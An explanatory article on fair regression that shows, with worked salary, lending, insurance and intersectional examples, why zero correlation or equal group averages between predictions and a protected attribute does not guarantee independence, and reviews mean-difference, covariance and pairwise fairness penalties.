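# Why uncorrelated regression predictions can still depend on a protected attribute

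## Regression, protected attributes and the meaning of independence

A regression model is a statistical rule that uses what an organisation knows about a person, the features X, to predict a number Ŷ, such as a salary, a first-year grade average or the cost of next year's insurance claims. Developers fit the rule to past cases with known outcomes Y, usually by minimising the average of the squared error (Y − Ŷ)². With unlimited data, the best rule by that measure predicts the average outcome among people who share the same features.

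Fair regression, a part of machine learning, studies how a model's numerical predictions Ŷ relate to a protected attribute A, a characteristic such as sex, race or age for which people seek fairness. Leaving A out of the features rarely removes this relationship, because a model can reconstruct A from the other features. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that a browsing history contains many items that each correlate weakly with sex but together predict it well. Researchers therefore put conditions on the prediction. Many methods remove the correlation between Ŷ and A and then treat the two as independent, which they may not be.

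### Who turns the number into a decision

The people who build a regression model often do not make the decisions based on it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *What is a credit score?* describes a credit score as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely someone is to repay on time. Companies use credit scores to approve or refuse mortgages and credit cards, to screen tenants, and to set interest rates and credit limits. So one company may use a score as a cutoff, while another uses the same score to set a price.

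In a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman to a third party, which then refused her a loan. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), SCHUFA argued that it only sent information and that its contractual partners made the decisions. The court did not accept that this exempted the score from the rules on automated decisions. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), scoring counts as an automated individual decision insofar as clients such as banks give it a determining role in granting credit.

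Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) observe in *Fair Regression* that practitioners resist tools that recommend a yes or a no because such tools limit their autonomy, while scores and rankings leave them room for judgement. In other settings, the predicted number is itself the decision. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), who wrote *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* at the insurer AXA, give insurance premiums and credit card limits as examples.

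One lender may refuse everyone with a score below 600, another may refuse everyone below 680, and a third may use the score to set interest rates. The developer usually cannot know how a lender will use the score, so a fairness property that holds at one cutoff, or only on average, may not hold for the next lender.

### Averages, distribution functions and quantiles

Suppose a company uses a model to recommend salaries for eight people, four in each of two groups. The table lists the recommendations, in thousands of dollars, from lowest to highest within each group.

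| Share of the group at or below this rank | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 60 |
| 1.00 | 60 | 90 |
| Group average | 40 | 60 |

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages together. To compute it here, we multiply each person's prediction minus the overall average of 50 by their value of A minus its average of 0.5, then average the eight products, which gives 5. The covariance is positive because group 1 tends to receive higher recommendations. Its size depends on the units, so statisticians usually divide it by the standard deviations of both quantities, here 20 and 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Correlation lies between −1 and 1 and measures only the straight-line part of a relation.

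With two groups, the covariance is the gap between the group averages times each group's share of people. For a gap of 20 and equal-sized groups, that is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5. Zero correlation is therefore equivalent to mean parity, which requires the average prediction to be the same in every group. With more than two groups, zero correlation doesn't guarantee mean parity. For example, three equal-sized groups coded 0, 1 and 2, with average predictions of 40, 50 and 40, have zero covariance but unequal averages. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) nevertheless presents the two conditions as equivalent in general.

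A group's distribution function (CDF) describes more than its average, because it gives the share of the group whose prediction is at most z, for each value z. At z = 50 it equals 0.75 in group 0 and 0.50 in group 1. The quantile function gives the prediction at each rank u between 0 and 1, which Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) define in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* as the smallest value at which the distribution function reaches u. At u = 0.5 it is 30 in group 0 and 50 in group 1. Both functions contain the same information, but a lender with a cutoff needs the distribution function, while a regulator who compares median pay needs the quantile function. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* that European and British pay-reporting rules emphasise medians and quartiles.

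### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Most statistical definitions of group fairness are versions or relaxations of three conditions on Ŷ, A and Y.

**Independence**, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, holds when the prediction has the same distribution for every value of A. If a salary tool satisfies it for men and women, equal shares of men and women receive recommendations above 80,000 dollars, between 30,000 and 35,000 dollars, and in any other range.

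**Separation** requires Ŷ to be independent of A among people with the same true outcome Y. For example, if a university predicts first-year grades at admission, the predictions for students who finish the year with an average of 3.0 should have the same distribution in each ethnic group.

**Sufficiency** reverses the roles of prediction and outcome, requiring Y to be independent of A among people with the same Ŷ. Among drivers with predicted claims of 500 euros, for example, actual claims should have the same distribution for the young and the old, so knowing a driver's age would not improve the prediction.

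Independence ignores the outcome Y, so a company can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it selects both at the same rate. In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) construct a case in which college grades determine the skill of younger job candidates while unrecorded work experience determines the skill of older ones. The most accurate predictor that satisfies independence still scores older candidates by their grades, so their salaries have nothing to do with their skill. Separation and sufficiency avoid this by using Y, but they inherit any flaws in Y. If past salaries reflect discrimination, a model can satisfy separation with respect to those salaries and pass the discrimination on. *Classification* also shows that ordinary training often comes close to sufficiency without intervention, at least for yes/no outcomes, so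 requiring it may change little.

### Two equivalent statements of independence

Agarwal and colleagues state independence through thresholds. For every group a and every value z,

P(Ŷ ≥ z | A = a) = P(Ŷ ≥ z).

The left side is the share of group a at or above z, and the right side is the same share for the whole population. Requiring them to be equal for all z is the same as requiring equal distribution functions, so any single cutoff a lender or employer picks selects the same share of each group. In the salary table, a cutoff of 60 selects one person in four from group 0 and two in four from group 1, so independence fails. A user who applies a different cutoff to each group can undo this guarantee.

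Independence can also be stated through averages. For every group a and every bounded function g,

E[g(Ŷ) | A = a] = E[g(Ŷ)],

where E stands for the average. A bounded function is any rule that converts a prediction into another number within fixed limits. Capping each salary at 60 is one such rule, and it gives the two groups of the table averages of 40 and 52.5.

The average of g(Ŷ) is equal across groups for every bounded function g exactly when the share of predictions at or above z is equal across groups for every threshold z. To see that the first condition implies the second, let g equal 1 when the prediction is at least z and 0 otherwise. Its average in a group is then the share of that group at or above z. Conversely, the shares at all thresholds determine the entire distribution of a numerical prediction, and the average of g(Ŷ) depends only on that distribution.

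Rychener and colleagues interpret the averages economically. If Ŷ sets a person's salary, g can represent how much satisfaction that person gets from each salary level. Suppose someone must judge the model before birth, without knowing their future group or tastes. Under independence, they expect the same satisfaction in either group, whatever their g turns out to be. Mean parity guarantees this only for people whose satisfaction rises linearly with salary. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding very low pay, or about the chance of very high pay, may still prefer to belong to one group.

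### Why yes/no predictions are easier

When a prediction Ŷ can only be 0 or 1, mean parity is enough for independence, because the average of Ŷ in a group is the share of people who receive a 1, and that share fixes the whole distribution. Any function g on the values 0 and 1 can be written as g(0) + (g(1) − g(0)) × Ŷ, which is a straight line in Ŷ, so groups with the same average of Ŷ also have the same average of every g. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) describes many fairness criteria as the equality between two groups of the average of a single test function. For demographic parity in a yes/no classifier, the test function is 1 for the people the classifier selects and 0 for everyone else.

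Equal group averages are not enough to make numerical predictions independent of a protected attribute. For a credit rating with five bands, independence between two groups requires four equalities, because once the groups have the same share of people in four bands, the fifth share must match too. A prediction that can take any value in an interval requires an equality at every threshold in the interval, since both groups must have the same share of predictions at or below it. Equal averages follow from these infinitely many equalities but do not guarantee them. Agarwal and colleagues identify this uncountable set of constraints as the main obstacle to an algorithm. They round predictions to a finite grid, which turns the problem into a family of yes/no problems, one for each grid point.

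Independence is also harder to measure in regression. An analyst can count how many people in each group fall into each category, but has to estimate densities or distribution functions from samples when predictions are continuous, as Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*. They note that some researchers have simplified the task by comparing only averages, which can miss harmful differences, such as unequal variances in the groups' scores.

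### Penalties and hard constraints

One way to build a chosen criterion into training is a hard constraint, where the developer limits the violation and looks for the most accurate model within that limit. Agarwal and colleagues allow each group's distribution function to differ from that of the whole population by at most a slack ε at every threshold. This bounds the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between two distribution functions. Wang and colleagues limit a different measure of distance between the groups' distributions. In both cases, a limit of zero means exact independence.

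A penalty is a term in the training loss that grows as the violation grows. Steinberg and colleagues minimise, in outline,

prediction error + γ × unfairness,

where the developer chooses the weight γ. Here the developer sets a price for unfairness and finds out afterwards how much of it remains.

The salary table shows the difference between a hard constraint and a penalty. Suppose its predictions are as accurate as the features allow, and the developer may only shift each group's predictions up or down as a block to narrow the gap d between the group averages, which is now 20. Moving the groups towards each other by equal amounts adds ((20 − d)/2)² to the average squared error. A hard constraint of d ≤ 4 gives a gap of 4 and adds 64 to the error. A penalty of γd² gives d = 20/(1 + 4γ), which is also 4 when γ = 1. The gap shrinks as γ grows, but no finite weight brings it to zero. A penalty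 proportional to the gap, γd, closes it completely at any weight of 10 or more. In this simple problem every limit corresponds to some weight, and the practical difference is whether the developer sets the limit or the weight.

Rychener and colleagues observe that hard fairness constraints often make the optimisation non-convex and unsuitable for gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains most neural networks, so practitioners typically relax them. A hard limit may also hold only approximately once the model is in use. Ruf and Detyniecki applied the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues to crime predictions for US communities, with a slack of 0.01. The KS disparity between communities with and without a white majority fell from 0.485 to 0.063 but remained well above the slack. The average squared error rose from 0.001 to 0.003, and the prediction for one community dropped by 0.722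 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Neither device can deliver more than the criterion inside it. A covariance penalty that reaches zero delivers zero covariance.

### Origins in educational testing

Fairness criteria based on regression and correlation are older than machine learning. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers in education and employment began looking for ways to measure whether tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this history. T. Anne Cleary proposed in the 1960s that a test is biased against a subgroup if the common regression line, which predicts later performance from test scores, consistently underpredicts its members' performance. She compared admission test scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little evidence of such bias.

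In 1971 Richard Darlington rewrote Cleary's criterion and several rivals as equations between correlations. One of his criteria required zero correlation between the score and the demographic variable. Hutchinson and Mitchell recognise this as today's demographic parity, which requires independence, though the match is exact only in special cases. One such case is joint normality, where the score and the attribute together follow a bell-shaped distribution and zero correlation implies independence. An attribute with only two values cannot be jointly normal with the score. The shortcut nevertheless carried over into machine learning. Agarwal and colleagues list several fair-regression methods from 2013 to 2018 that limited a small number of moments, such as the correlation, and left the rest of the distribution free.

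## Why zero correlation does not give independence

Darlington's criterion of zero correlation is the weakest of three conditions. A prediction that is independent of the protected attribute has the same average in every group, and a prediction with the same average in every group has zero correlation with the attribute. Neither implication holds in reverse.

### The chain of implications

Independence implies mean parity because a distribution determines its own average. If Ŷ has the same distribution in every group, then for every group a

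E[Ŷ | A = a] = E[Ŷ].

Mean parity implies zero correlation because the covariance depends on the predictions only through the group averages. Everyone in a group has the same value of A, so replacing each person's prediction with the group average leaves the covariance unchanged:

Cov(Ŷ, A) = E[(A − E[A]) × Ŷ] = E[(A − E[A]) × E[Ŷ | A]].

Under mean parity, E[Ŷ | A] is the constant E[Ŷ], so it can be taken out of the average. It then multiplies E[A − E[A]], which is zero because deviations from an average cancel.

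The example of three groups with average predictions of 40, 50 and 40 showed that zero correlation does not imply mean parity. Mean parity does not imply independence either, because two groups can have the same average prediction but different spreads. For example, if half of one group receives 40 and half receives 60, while half of the other receives 20 and half receives 80, both groups average 50, but only the second has predictions above 60. When the attribute has only two values, zero correlation is equivalent to mean parity, so any remaining dependence must come from differences between the two distributions other than their means.

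Some researchers treat equal averages as if they guaranteed independence. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, define demographic parity as equal average premiums and state that it implies independence. They measure it by dividing women's average premium by men's, with 1 as the ideal value. Their example is Irish private health insurance, where everyone in a plan pays the same premium. Within a plan, that premium is independent of sex because it does not vary, which is a much stronger property than equal averages. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, instead require full independence, because groups in a regression task can have the same average but different distributions. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) also uses the term for equal distributions, so papers published within months of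 each other use the same name for two different conditions.

### Two groups with the same outcomes and different predictions

Suppose a lender predicts how reliably applicants will repay, on a scale where higher is better. The true outcome Y has the same distribution in two equal-sized groups, N(50, 12.5²), meaning a normal distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 12.5. The lender knows one feature X from each applicant's credit file, and in both groups

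Y = 50 + X + noise,

where X and the noise are independent, normal and average zero. The groups differ only in how much of the variation comes from X and how much from the noise.

| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of X | 5 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| Share of the variance of Y that X explains | 16% | 64% |
| Distribution of the best prediction, 50 + X | N(50, 5²) | N(50, 10²) |
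| Share with a prediction above 40 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Share with a prediction above 60 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Share with a true outcome above 60 | 21.2% | 21.2% |

The best prediction is 50 + X in both groups, so the lender never uses A. Both groups have an average prediction of 50, so the correlation between Ŷ and A is zero. A penalty on the correlation would not change this model.

A lender who approves everyone above 60 approves about seven times as large a share of group 1 as of group 0, although equal shares of the two groups deserve it. The cutoff is two standard deviations above the average in group 0 but only one in group 1. The advantage reverses at a cutoff of 40, where a lender who wants to exclude only the worst risks rejects 15.9% of group 1 and 2.3% of group 0. At a cutoff of 50, half of each group passes. The example illustrates a warning in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019)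 that parity at one threshold does not guarantee parity at others.

The KS distance between the groups is about 0.16, and the gap between their cumulative distributions is largest at predictions of 43.2 and 56.8. In group 0, 8.7% of people have predictions above 56.8, compared with 24.8% in group 1. Comparing the groups at the same percentile gives the difference in the units of the prediction. The 90th percentile is 56.4 in group 0 and 62.8 in group 1.

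Checking the average error as well would not reveal the problem. Two earlier criteria for fair regression, proposed by Calders and colleagues, require equal average predictions and equal average errors across groups. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) object in *Error Parity Fairness* that both ignore the shapes of the distributions. The lender's model satisfies both, because its errors average zero in each group, but its typical error is about 50% larger in group 0. Gursoy and Kakadiaris propose testing whether the groups' errors have the same distribution, then comparing their average, variance, skewness and kurtosis to find where any difference lies.

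### Why weaker features narrow the predictions

Even the best predictions differ in spread between two groups when the features explain more of the outcome in one group than in the other. The variance of these predictions equals the variance of the outcome multiplied by the share that the features explain. Here the outcome has a variance of 156.25, and the features explain 16% of it in one group and 64% in the other, so the predictions have variances of 25 and 100 and standard deviations of 5 and 10. If the features explained nothing, the model would predict 50 for everyone and nobody would pass a cutoff of 60, whereas 21.2% would pass if the features explained everything and predictions equaled outcomes.

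The economist Claire Lazar Reich describes the effect on individuals in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (2021), which reworks a 1977 model of statistical discrimination by Aigner and Cain. Let γ be the share of a group's variance that the score captures. Among people with a true outcome y, the average score is

(1 − γ) × group average + γ × y.

A smaller γ pulls the scores closer to the group average. In the lender's example, applicants with a true outcome of 65 receive an average prediction of 52.4 if they belong to group 0 and 59.6 if they belong to group 1. Reliable borrowers in group 0 therefore look close to average, and worse than equally reliable borrowers in group 1. Unreliable borrowers in group 0 benefit, because their predictions are also pulled close to 50.

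Real credit scores show a milder version of this contrast. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to mortgage and demographic data and studied how well a widely used score predicted later default. The share of variation in default that the score explained was 16 to 18% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Neither training a separate model for each group nor weighting the groups differently in training narrowed the difference much. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer past loans or shorter histories, accounted for about half of it. Blattner and Nelson conclude that better modelling cannot solve the problem, because the files contain less information about these applicants.

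A gap of this size has a much smaller effect than the gap between 16% and 64%. As a rough translation, suppose the features explain 64% of the variance in group 1 and 17% less than that, about 53%, in group 0. The standard deviation of group 0's predictions is then 9.1, and 13.6% of group 0 exceeds 60, compared with 15.9% of group 1. The relative difference grows at stricter cutoffs, with 1.4% of group 0 and 2.3% of group 1 exceeding 70. Real groups usually differ in their averages too, so a model that equalises the averages may remove the more visible disparity and leave this one.

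### A continuous attribute

When the attribute is itself a number, such as age, zero correlation doesn't even guarantee equal averages. Let A have a distribution that is symmetric about zero, and let Ŷ = A². Then

Cov(Ŷ, A) = E[A³] − E[A²] × E[A] = 0,

because positive and negative values of A cancel in both E[A³] and E[A]. Yet A determines Ŷ completely. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, use this case, with A spread evenly between −1 and 1, to show the limits of the usual correlation coefficient.

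An insurer could produce the same pattern with a premium that falls and then rises with age. Suppose its customers' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 70, and the premium follows a parabola from 600 euros at age 20 down to 400 at 45 and back up to 600 at 70. The correlation between age and premium is zero, and the best-fitting straight line is flat.

A fairness method that removes correlation can create exact symmetry. If the same ages are coded from 0 to 1 and the prediction is A², the prediction rises with age, and their correlation is 0.97. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1, so subtracting the linear part gives A² − A. This has zero correlation with age and equals (A − ½)² − ¼, a parabola centred on the middle of the age range. The correction turns a prediction that favours the old into one that favours the young and the old over the middle-aged. Measures that allow for curved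 relations would detect the dependence in both cases.

*fairret* (2023), which describes a framework for fairness penalties, contains a related warning about gender. Suppose a data set records how far each person identifies as a woman on a scale from 0 to 1, and some non-binary people choose 0.5. If men (at 0) and women (at 1) both receive an average prediction of 50 and people at 0.5 receive 40, the covariance is zero whenever the data contain as many men as women, whether the people at 0.5 make up a third of the population or 2%.

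### Attributes with several categories

Ethnicity and marital status have no natural order, so any covariance computed from category codes depends on how the codes are assigned. In the example of three groups with averages of 40, 50 and 40, swapping the codes of the last two groups raises the covariance from zero to 3.3 without changing any prediction.

The remedy is a separate indicator for each category k, equal to 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Writing p for the share of people in the category,

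Cov(Ŷ, indicator of k) = p × (E[Ŷ | A = k] − E[Ŷ]).

This covariance is zero exactly when the category's average prediction equals the overall average, so requiring zero covariance for every category gives mean parity. In the example, the three covariances are −1.1, 2.2 and −1.1. The covariances always sum to zero because the indicators sum to 1 for every person, so a developer can leave out the constraint for one category.

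The factor p makes the covariance small for small categories even when they are far from the overall average. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) compares categories in pairs instead, with one indicator for each pair. It contains a proof, for yes/no predictions, that the gap between categories i and j equals the absolute covariance within the pair multiplied by

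2 + p(i)/p(j) + p(j)/p(i).

The same algebra applies to the average of any numerical prediction. For two equally common categories, the multiplier is 4. In the paper's data on income and marital status, the largest category holds 52% of people and the smallest 2%, which gives a multiplier of 28. The same limit on the covariance would therefore allow a gap seven times as large between these two categories as between two equally common ones.

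Merging categories creates a different problem. Lee and colleagues trained models on COMPAS, a data set about defendants' risk of reoffending. When they applied their fairness penalty only to the split between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants, the gap between those two groups shrank, but disparities among the finer ethnic categories remained.

### Two attributes at once

A prediction can be independent of each of two attributes and still depend on their combination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population in which race (black or white) and gender (male or female) are independent and evenly split, and a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. The table gives a regression version, in which the prediction is 60 for black men and white women and 40 for everyone else.

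| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | 60 | half 40, half 60 |
| Black | 60 | 40 | half 40, half 60 |
| Both | half 40, half 60 | half 40, half 60 | half 40, half 60 |

Race and gender together determine the prediction exactly, but men, women, black people and white people all have the same distribution of predictions. The prediction is therefore independent of each attribute on its own, and a better measure of dependence than covariance would not help if the developer applied it to race and gender separately.

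Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and report that standard machine-learning methods produce similar violations on real data. But if a prediction is independent of race and gender jointly, it is also independent of each separately, because the distribution for women, for example, is a mixture of identical distributions for black and white women.

For a few categorical attributes, a developer can treat each combination as its own category. *Holistic Generalized Linear Models* (2022) does this in an example with US census data, creating an indicator for every combination of sex and race before limiting the covariances. In the table above, the indicator for black women has a covariance of −2.5 with the prediction, so the method would detect the dependence. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes/no attribute, and ten such attributes produce 1,024 groups. A developer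 also cannot require equal treatment of every conceivable subgroup. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect classifier is unfair to a group defined afterward as the people it misclassified. They therefore require fairness for a large but structured family of subgroups.

### When the weaker condition is enough

In some situations zero correlation or mean parity does amount to independence.

| Situation | Condition that gives independence |
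|---|---|
| Ŷ and A each take two values | Zero correlation |
| Ŷ takes two values, A takes several | Mean parity |
| Ŷ and A are jointly normal | Zero correlation |
| Two groups whose predictions differ only by a shift | Zero correlation |
| Several groups whose predictions differ only by a shift | Mean parity |

With two groups, zero correlation between the prediction and the group means that both groups have the same average prediction. If the prediction can only be 0 or 1, equal averages also mean equal distributions, so the prediction is independent of the group. The same holds for any two values, such as when an insurer charges every customer either 400 or 600 euros. The result fails once the insurer adds a third price, because two groups can then have the same average price while one of them receives the middle price more often.

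**Joint normality.** If Ŷ and A are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then among people with A = a the prediction is normal with

average E[Ŷ] + ρ × (σ(Ŷ)/σ(A)) × (a − E[A]) and variance σ(Ŷ)² × (1 − ρ²),

where σ stands for the standard deviation. Only the average depends on a, and it stops doing so when ρ = 0. A linear model produces a jointly normal pair when its features and the attribute are jointly normal, since weighted sums of such variables keep that property. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) extends the argument to separation. For a linear predictor in the jointly normal case, zero covariance between prediction and attribute among people with the same outcome is enough for separation.

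Categorical attributes cannot meet this condition, so the pair (Ŷ, A) in the lender's example is not jointly normal, even though the predictions are normal within each group. Early work on test fairness did not address this problem. Darlington restated Cleary's criterion as an equation between correlations. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe this restatement is valid only if the score, the outcome and the demographic variable are jointly normal, an assumption Darlington did not mention.

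Zero correlation does not guarantee independence even if Ŷ and A are each normally distributed. Let A be a standard normal variable, toss a fair coin for each person, and let Ŷ equal A for heads and −A for tails. Ŷ is then also standard normal, and its covariance with A is zero because the two cases cancel. But Ŷ still depends on A, since people with A near 0 always receive predictions near 0, while people with A = 2 receive either 2 or −2. Ŷ and A are not jointly normal, because that would require every weighted sum of them to be normal. Their sum Ŷ + A is zero for half of the population, which is impossible for a normal variable with nonzero variance.

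Equal averages imply equal distributions if the groups differ only by a shift, meaning each group's distribution is a copy of the others moved up or down by a fixed amount. A developer can check for this by comparing predictions at the same rank, because a pure shift makes the gap the same at every rank. In the salary table of the first section, the gaps are 20, 20, 10 and 30 thousand dollars from the lowest rank to the highest, so the groups differ by more than a shift. Subtracting the average gap of 20 from everyone in group 1 leaves it with 20, 30, 40 and 70, while group 0 has 20, 30, 50 and 60. Both averages are now 40, but half of group 0 and only a quarter of group 1 receive at least 50.

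Charpentier and colleagues built synthetic data in which one group's outcomes are higher by 15 and also contain an extra term, 2(X₁ − 5)², where X₁ is one of the features. This term is 0 for people with X₁ = 5 and 18 for people with X₁ = 2 or 8. If the 15 were the only difference, equalising the groups' averages would fully correct for it. With the extra term, equalising the averages still subtracts the same amount from everyone in the group, which is too much for people near X₁ = 5 and too little for people far from it.

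The shift condition applies to the predictions, so a developer cannot verify it from the outcomes. The lender's two groups have identical outcomes, but their predictions differ in spread.

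## Mean-difference and covariance penalties

The earliest fair-regression methods worked on averages. They limit or penalise either the gap between the groups' average predictions or the covariance between prediction and attribute. For two groups, the gap is

G = E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ | A = 0].

### Equal averages in linear regression

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) were the first to study linear regression under constraints that control the effect of an attribute such as gender. They minimised the squared error while requiring the groups to have either the same average prediction (G = 0) or the same average residual, which is the outcome minus the prediction. They derived the solutions analytically and tested them on crime prediction and on data that came in batches with systematic differences. Equal average residuals make the gap in predictions equal to the gap in outcomes, so no model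 can satisfy both conditions if the groups' average outcomes differ.

A linear model predicts Ŷ = b + wᵀX, where b is a constant and wᵀX is the sum of a person's features, each multiplied by its weight. If δ lists the differences between the groups' average features, then G = wᵀδ. Equal averages therefore amount to one linear equation in the weights. Du, Wu and Tong (2021), in *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias*, solve the problem in closed form, and for a model with a constant their solution is equivalent to changing the weights to

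w − (G / δᵀS⁻¹δ) × S⁻¹δ.

Here w holds the ordinary least-squares weights, G is the gap they produce, and S is the covariance matrix of the features across everyone. The change adds G²/(δᵀS⁻¹δ) to the average squared error on the training data.

Suppose a salary tool uses work experience and a test score, which are uncorrelated overall, and pays 6,000 dollars for each standard deviation of either. Group 1 averages 1 standard deviation more experience than the other group, which is the same size, and 0.5 standard deviations more on the test, so G is 9,000 dollars. The formula changes the weights to −1,200 dollars for experience and 2,400 dollars for the test. The gap is now zero, but the tool pays people less for having more experience. Whenever one group has a higher average on every feature, a linear model that gives both groups the same average prediction must give at least one feature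 a negative weight or ignore them all.

With salaries in thousands of dollars, this correction adds 64.8 to the average squared error. Shifting each group's salaries by a constant would add only 20.25 and keep both weights, but the tool would then need A as an input to set a salary. In either case, the added error grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so closing half the gap adds a quarter as much error as closing all of it.

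Part of a gap may also have an accepted explanation. Suppose a tool recommends 70,000 dollars for every engineer and 40,000 for every clerk, and 60% of the men but 30% of the women are engineers. Men then average 58,000 dollars and women 49,000, although the tool recommends the same amount for men and women in the same job. Ogura (2020) objects that the mean difference counts such differences as discrimination. Calders and colleagues had already used propensity modelling to separate out these explained differences. A propensity score is the probability that someone belongs to a group given explanatory attributes such as occupation, so comparing men and women with the same score leaves out the part of the gap that occupation explains. The developer still has to decide which attributes count as legitimate explanations.

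Equal averages in the training data may also not hold for the people who later receive predictions. Du and colleagues consider a model of college achievement that can be trained only on admitted students, because nobody observes how other applicants would have done. A model that is fair among admitted students may be unfair among all applicants. They address this with a method based on the economist James Heckman's, which models who gets selected and adds a variable derived from that model to the regression.

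### The covariance constraint

In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) developed the covariance constraint for yes/no classifiers. Such a classifier gives each person a signed distance from its decision boundary, positive for acceptance and negative for rejection. Their target was the "80% rule" used in US employment law, under which one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other's. This ratio is a non-convex function of the weights, so a training algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution. Zafar and colleagues limit a simpler quantity instead,

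−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (Aᵢ − Ā) × distanceᵢ ≤ c,

where N is the number of people, Ā is the average of A, and c is a threshold that the developer chooses. They also reverse the problem and minimise the covariance while letting the training loss rise by at most a chosen share, for employers who can justify some disparity by business necessity. Both versions use A only in training, so the finished classifier can make decisions without it.

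In regression, the prediction Ŷ takes the place of the distance. If A is 0 or 1 and π is the share of people with A = 1, then

Cov(Ŷ, A) = E[A × Ŷ] − E[A] × E[Ŷ]
= π × E[Ŷ | A = 1] − π × (π × E[Ŷ | A = 1] + (1 − π) × E[Ŷ | A = 0])
= π(1 − π) × G.

The covariance constraint is therefore the equal-averages constraint on a different scale, and the scale matters when the developer allows some violation. A limit of c = 1 on the covariance allows a gap of 4 between equal-sized groups, 11 if one group makes up 10% of the population, and 126 if it makes up 0.8%. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, point out that Zafar and colleagues absorbed the factor π(1 − π) into c. To limit the gap to τ, a developer should set c = π(1 − π)τ.

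The covariance is also hard to estimate for small groups. In one of Zafar and colleagues' data sets, the racial category "Other" made up 0.8% of people, and the classifier did not reach parity for it. They attribute this to an inaccurate covariance estimate.

For a classifier, zero covariance and equal acceptance rates are different conditions. Zafar and colleagues state that equal acceptance rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large enough training set, but this is not true in general. If everyone in one group has a distance of 1 from the decision boundary and everyone in the other a distance of 10, all on the accepted side, the classifier accepts everybody, yet with equal-sized groups the covariance is 2.25. In their experiments, lower covariance was associated with more equal acceptance rates, but they describe this relation as only empirically observed.

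### Penalties on pairs of people

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, compare people in pairs, one from each group. Each pair has a weight k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ), which is larger when the two true outcomes are closer. Averaging over all pairs, they define

group penalty = (average of k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) × (Ŷᵢ − Ŷⱼ))²,

individual penalty = average of k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) × (Ŷᵢ − Ŷⱼ)².

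Under the group penalty, a pair in which the group 1 member receives the higher prediction can offset a pair in which the group 0 member does. The individual penalty squares each difference before averaging, so the differences can't cancel. For yes/no outcomes, a hybrid penalty lets differences cancel only among pairs with the same outcome.

If k is 1 for every pair, the group penalty is simply G². The individual penalty is then

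G² + Var(Ŷ | A = 1) + Var(Ŷ | A = 0),

because the average squared difference between independent draws from two distributions is the squared gap between their means plus both variances. The table applies each quantity to the lender's two groups, N(50, 5²) and N(50, 10²).

| Quantity | Formula | Zero when | Value for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared mean difference | G² | Averages are equal | 0 |
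| Covariance | π(1 − π)G | Averages are equal | 0 |
| Group penalty, k = 1 | G² | Averages are equal | 0 |
| Individual penalty, k = 1 | G² + both variances | Everyone has the same prediction | 125 |

For numerical outcomes, Berk and colleagues used k = exp(−(Yᵢ − Yⱼ)²), with outcomes in standard deviations. A pair with equal outcomes has weight 1, and a pair two standard deviations apart has weight 0.02. The weighted differences still cancel for the lender, because the outcomes in both groups follow the same distribution, symmetric about 50. The individual penalty is still zero only for a constant prediction, since every pair has a positive weight.

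Training against the individual penalty shrinks the spread of the lender's predictions, but the two groups' distributions still differ. With k = 1 and a weight of λ on the penalty, the best predictions are 50 + X/(1 + 2λ) in both groups. At λ = 0.5 the standard deviations fall from 5 and 10 to 2.5 and 5, so one is still twice the other. If the lender lowers the cutoff from 60 to 55, it approves the same share of each group as before, and the KS distance does not change.

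The group penalty fails because positive and negative differences cancel, and the individual penalty is too strict because it compares every person in one group with every person in the other. Wang and colleagues compare predictions at the same rank in each group, so their distance is zero exactly when the two distributions match. The mean gap G is the average of the gaps between these predictions. In the lender's example, the gaps are negative below the median and positive above it, and they sum to zero, so G is zero.

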